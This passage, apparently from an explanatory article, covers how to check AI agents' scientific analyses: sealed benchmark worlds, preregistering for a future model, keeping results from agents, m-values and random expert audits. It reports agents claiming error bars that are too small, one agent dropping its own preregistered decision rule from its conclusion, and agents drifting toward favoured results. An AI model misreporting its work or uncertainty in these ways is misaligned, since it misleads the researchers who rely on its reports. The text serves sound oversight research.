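| Overconfident | 0.5 | Typical size 1 | 0.84 | 18% |
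| Biased | 1 | Typical size 1, plus 1 too high every time | 1.00 | 14% |
| Failing | 1 | Typical size 1, but no result on half the worlds | 2.25 | 1% |

The 25% means the less precise analysis is as good as the expert's would be with a quarter of the data. For the failing analysis, the table uses the penalty for a missing Higgs mass, about 4.5 per world. A program would get the same penalty for giving the middle of the allowed range with a very wide uncertainty.

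The real benchmark also deducts points for faults such as a statistical model that fits the data badly. Novák and colleagues tested the scoring with deliberately faulty submissions. On the Higgs mass task, a submission that always reported a memorised value scored less than 1%, and one that understated its uncertainties scored 34%. A submission that overstated them threefold still scored 88%, perhaps because the evaluator recalculates the uncertainties from the program's statistical model instead of using the reported ones.

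### What the agents scored

Novák and colleagues tested eleven models on four tasks, with nine sessions per model on each task. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. On three of the tasks, no session matched the expert.

Results varied a lot between sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% on the Higgs mass task, but its best session reached 89%. The agents scored no higher with an expert's plan than with a shorter description of the physics. The highest reasoning setting didn't help Claude either, although it raised the average cost of a session from $34 to $69.

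The agents often reported uncertainties as small as the expert's, but their errors exceeded those uncertainties more often than the expert's did. An error bar is an agent's judgement of how far off its own answer might be, so error bars that are too small are another form of overconfidence, which a reader would probably mistake for precision.

### Why a high score may not carry over

On one task, which corrects the measured energy of jets (sprays of particles), six Gemini sessions beat the expert. Their corrections for the energy scale were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but they claimed about half the uncertainty. The expert had allowed for possible errors in the simulation's physics. The sealed worlds didn't vary that physics, so the expert lost points for caution that might be necessary with real collisions. Novák and colleagues suggest adding worlds made with other simulation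 programs.

The biologist would face the same difficulty with artificial images. Heavy smoothing merges crowded cells, but the smoothed threshold would still pass the test if her colleague drew only cells that never touch. She can only test for conditions that someone thought to include, and even a perfect count wouldn't explain why the drug reduces cell number.

On the Higgs mass task, programs with low scores often failed a test of how well their statistical model fitted the data. Physicists can also run this test on real collisions because it doesn't require the true answer. It can reveal a bad model, but an analysis can fit the data well and still be biased.

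Building such a benchmark takes far more work than running it, because experts have to build the worlds and write the reference analyses. They also have to limit how often anyone can use the worlds, because an agent that received its score after every attempt and kept the best program would be using the sealed worlds as practice data.

### A plan written before the results

Even when a method does well on hidden tests, an agent may have tried several methods on the real data and chosen the one that gave the most welcome answer. *Preregistration* guards against this by having researchers publish a timestamped hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to suit the results.

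This protection fails when the measurements come from a language model, because the researcher can run the model before preregistering. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a programme helps people eat less, and has a model read food diaries and judge which of two days each person ate fewer calories on. The researcher could try twenty prompts on Monday, find one that favours the programme, and preregister it on Tuesday. The preregistration would have a genuine timestamp even though the researcher already knew the result.

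Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, then preregisters them along with the statistical test and precise rules for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts, and nobody can have tried the prompts on that model in advance.

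The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One asked what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 came from an AI. They took the true share to be zero because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other used 100 pairs of food diaries from people who had received no programme, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

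A hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Of the seven hacks that worked on the last model before the registration, only one worked on the first qualifying model released after it.

The test was rather easy to pass, though. With 100 diaries, a rate of 53% could easily be chance, and Thomas and colleagues note that a significant result would need 59%. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached 59%. Their published results also show that 24% of all usable combinations reached 53%, and that those that reached it on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time. Success on one model therefore hardly predicted success on the next, as one would expect if most of these hacks were luck. In the review task, 12% of all combinations were hacks, but 26%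 of the successful ones worked again on the next model, so some of those prompts probably had a lasting effect.

Removing lucky results is still worthwhile, since luck is much of what p-hacking exploits. The protocol stopped at least 60% of hacks even when the researcher registered the most promising combination. In the diary task, the protocol also detected real effects about as often as testing the same model again did. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would have been less protective, because a researcher could still hack four of the six models released after the registration with at least one combination.

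The main inconvenience is waiting for the next qualifying model, which would have taken a median of ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day during the period studied. The protocol can't detect a bias that many models share. If a prompt pushes every model towards the same wrong answer, the next model will give that answer too, which will look like confirmation.

### Keeping the results from an analysis agent

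The data usually exist before the analysis starts, but the agent may not have seen them. The biologist could give it the 12 practice images, have it submit its method, exclusion rules and statistical test, and only then release the other 60. This would take her almost no effort, and it would stop the agent from choosing a test because it gave a significant result. But if the plan called for heavy smoothing, the count would still be wrong.

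*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) enforces a similar order across 324 published papers. The agents that rebuild and review each dataset are not allowed to test how the treatment relates to any outcome. Another agent then finalizes the full list of alternative analyses, and how to judge their significance, before any agent estimates one of them. A script checks the files after each step, and no agent checks its own work. The agents also can't read anyone else's critique or replication of the paper.

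Such rules are more reliable than telling an agent to follow its plan. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code sometimes wrote down a decision rule and then left it out of its conclusion. A person, or at least a separate program, has to compare the final report with the plan.

Experiments on AI agents also need preregistration, because researchers can rerun an agent until it behaves as they expected. Vaccaro (2026) offers a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and asks journals, conferences and funders to make preregistration standard for this research.

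### What the m-value measures

A plan is no help to someone reading a finished report that never had one. The *m-value* proposed by Miao and colleagues can still show whether the result is unusual among the other analyses that someone could have run. A p-value asks how often a result this extreme would occur with different data and the same analysis, assuming there is no real effect. The m-value keeps the data and varies the analysis:

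m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

Suppose the biologist's agent reports a large fall in cell number. She has other agents run 200 reasonable analyses of the same images, and three of them find a fall at least as large. That share, 3/200 = 0.015, is doubled to give m = 0.03, because a surprisingly large rise would have been just as notable. If reported results were random draws from these analyses, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05.

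Two hundred analyses give only a rough estimate of the m-value. If the analyses are independent, finding three in the tail is compatible with a true m-value from about 0.006 to 0.09. But analyses from the same agent run resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Miao and colleagues allow for this in their intervals by resampling whole runs.

### Estimating the m-value with agents

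Miao and colleagues estimate m-values with a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes the belief descriptions for a new question, and agents then log their analyses as they did in the immigration experiment. The analyses that pass AI review form the comparison set.

For the immigration question, that set contains the 4,392 analyses that passed, out of about 6,000. It cost about $100 to produce and can be reused for every claim about that question. The middle 95% of the analyses had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

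The researchers then placed 897 analyses from 42 human teams within this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 5% expected from random draws, and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with 1% expected. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, 2.4 times the rate among the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also arise because people analyse data differently from agents. About 20% of the human analyses used a family of statistical models that the agents never tried. The teams also supplied an average of 21 analyses each, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the roughly 121 extreme results.

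### How much the answer depends on the agents

The m-value can change even when the reported result doesn't. If the biologist's agents had run another 100 analyses, none of them extreme, her m-value would have fallen from 0.03 to 0.02. If instead a more lenient reviewer had accepted five more analyses with very large falls, it would have risen to 0.08.

To test this, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison set for the immigration question with Codex and GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6. The m-values of the human results under the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93, and in 93% of cases the two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05.

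Even a high rank correlation can't show that either agent's distribution has the right width. A human result's m-value falls steadily as the result moves away from the middle of an agent's distribution. If one agent's results followed the same symmetric pattern as another's but spread twice as widely around the same middle, every human result would keep its rank, but far fewer would have m-values below 0.05.

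The agreement at 0.05 is better evidence, but most results were far from that threshold. If both sets flagged 13.5% of the results, they would agree 77% of the time by chance, and at 93% agreement, about a quarter of the results flagged with one agent would not be flagged with the other. The m-value is therefore fairly stable for describing the human results as a whole, but less so for judging a single result near the threshold.

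Both versions also used the same prompts, which listed seven kinds of choice for the agents to vary. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) contrasts this with an experiment by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, whose agents had more freedom. About a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from those agents' work didn't fit a fixed list of categories, and at least one choice missing from that list changed a conclusion. Two different agents can give similar m-values because both follow the same incomplete list.

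*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) instead lists the possible analyses once and removes invalid ones before anyone has an estimate. This prevents an agent from drifting towards a result over ten rounds, but the outcome still depends on who wrote the list.

Gunsilius and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a small m-value doesn't test whether the effect exists. A large m-value can also mislead, because a wrong cell count would look typical if most of the sampled methods merged touching cells. The method Gunsilius and colleagues propose keeps the agent and prompt the same and varies the data, to measure how the agent's habit of selecting results distorts its p-values. It doesn't require a list of the alternatives, but it measures something different from the m-value and so can't replace it.

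### Expert audits of a random sample

An expert who checks cases against the original data can find errors that no agent or reviewer anticipated. This is slow, so the expert usually checks only some cases. Choosing those cases at random lets the expert estimate how often the rest are wrong.

Suppose an expert checks 30 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 9.5%, the chance of this result would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the check rules out only error rates above about 9.5%. The table gives the corresponding limits for larger samples and for samples in which the expert finds one error.

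| Cases checked | Highest plausible error rate, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate, one error found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a sample contains no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about three divided by the number of cases checked. Halving that limit means checking twice as many cases, so it takes a lot of work to show that errors are very rare.

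The calculation also holds only if the expert notices every error. In Zhang and Branson's study, the second expert identified only 60% of the mistakes that the first had marked. If an expert with that detection rate found no errors in 30 cases, the result would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 16%.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that keep a review of research on human–AI collaboration up to date. One agent audited the data that other agents had extracted from a sample of 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if the auditor missed nothing, up to about 10% of the papers in the full review could still contain such an error, because the sample was so small. The system's developers also checked 30 papers themselves at each step, but they call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

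Audits are much better at revealing common errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries. The review found 68 faulty tasks (34%), which puts the rate for all 1,534 tasks between roughly 28% and 41%. The benchmark's maintainers had also reviewed it by hand, but their later update left 47 of the 68 faults in place. Reference solutions therefore need auditing as well.

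### Which cases to check

Checking only the cases that look wrong gives a biased picture. *NumTrace* (2026) tests whether agents that write financial reports can trace their numbers to company filings. It first examined only the claims by Claude that its automated scorer had marked as failed, and found 18 kinds of scoring mistake. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. But checking only failed claims can't find bad claims that the scorer has passed.

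They then froze the scorer, and a financial analyst checked a random sample of 420 items that included both passed and failed claims. The analyst found that the scorer had wrongly passed some claims and wrongly failed others. When the sample was weighted to match all the claims, the analyst's pass rate was 88.0%, compared with the scorer's 90.6%.

This kind of sampling lets an expert spend more time on suspicious cases without distorting the total. Peng and colleagues used it to estimate how often agents' reports relied on invalid evidence. They also tried three AI judges, but the judges agreed only moderately with the experts and gave conflicting overall rates, so the researchers used the experts' estimate. That estimate came from only 40 cases, so its interval was 30 percentage points wide.

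The biologist could audit the analysis by counting the cells herself in ten of the 60 images, chosen at random. If the agent had miscounted half of the images, the chance of picking only correctly counted ones would be about 1 in 2,500. If it had miscounted only three, she would miss all of them 57% of the time. Ten images would very probably be enough to expose the merged cells, which affect nearly every crowded image. She wouldn't learn from them that the agent had tried 24 specifications, or that all 30 treated images came from three dishes.
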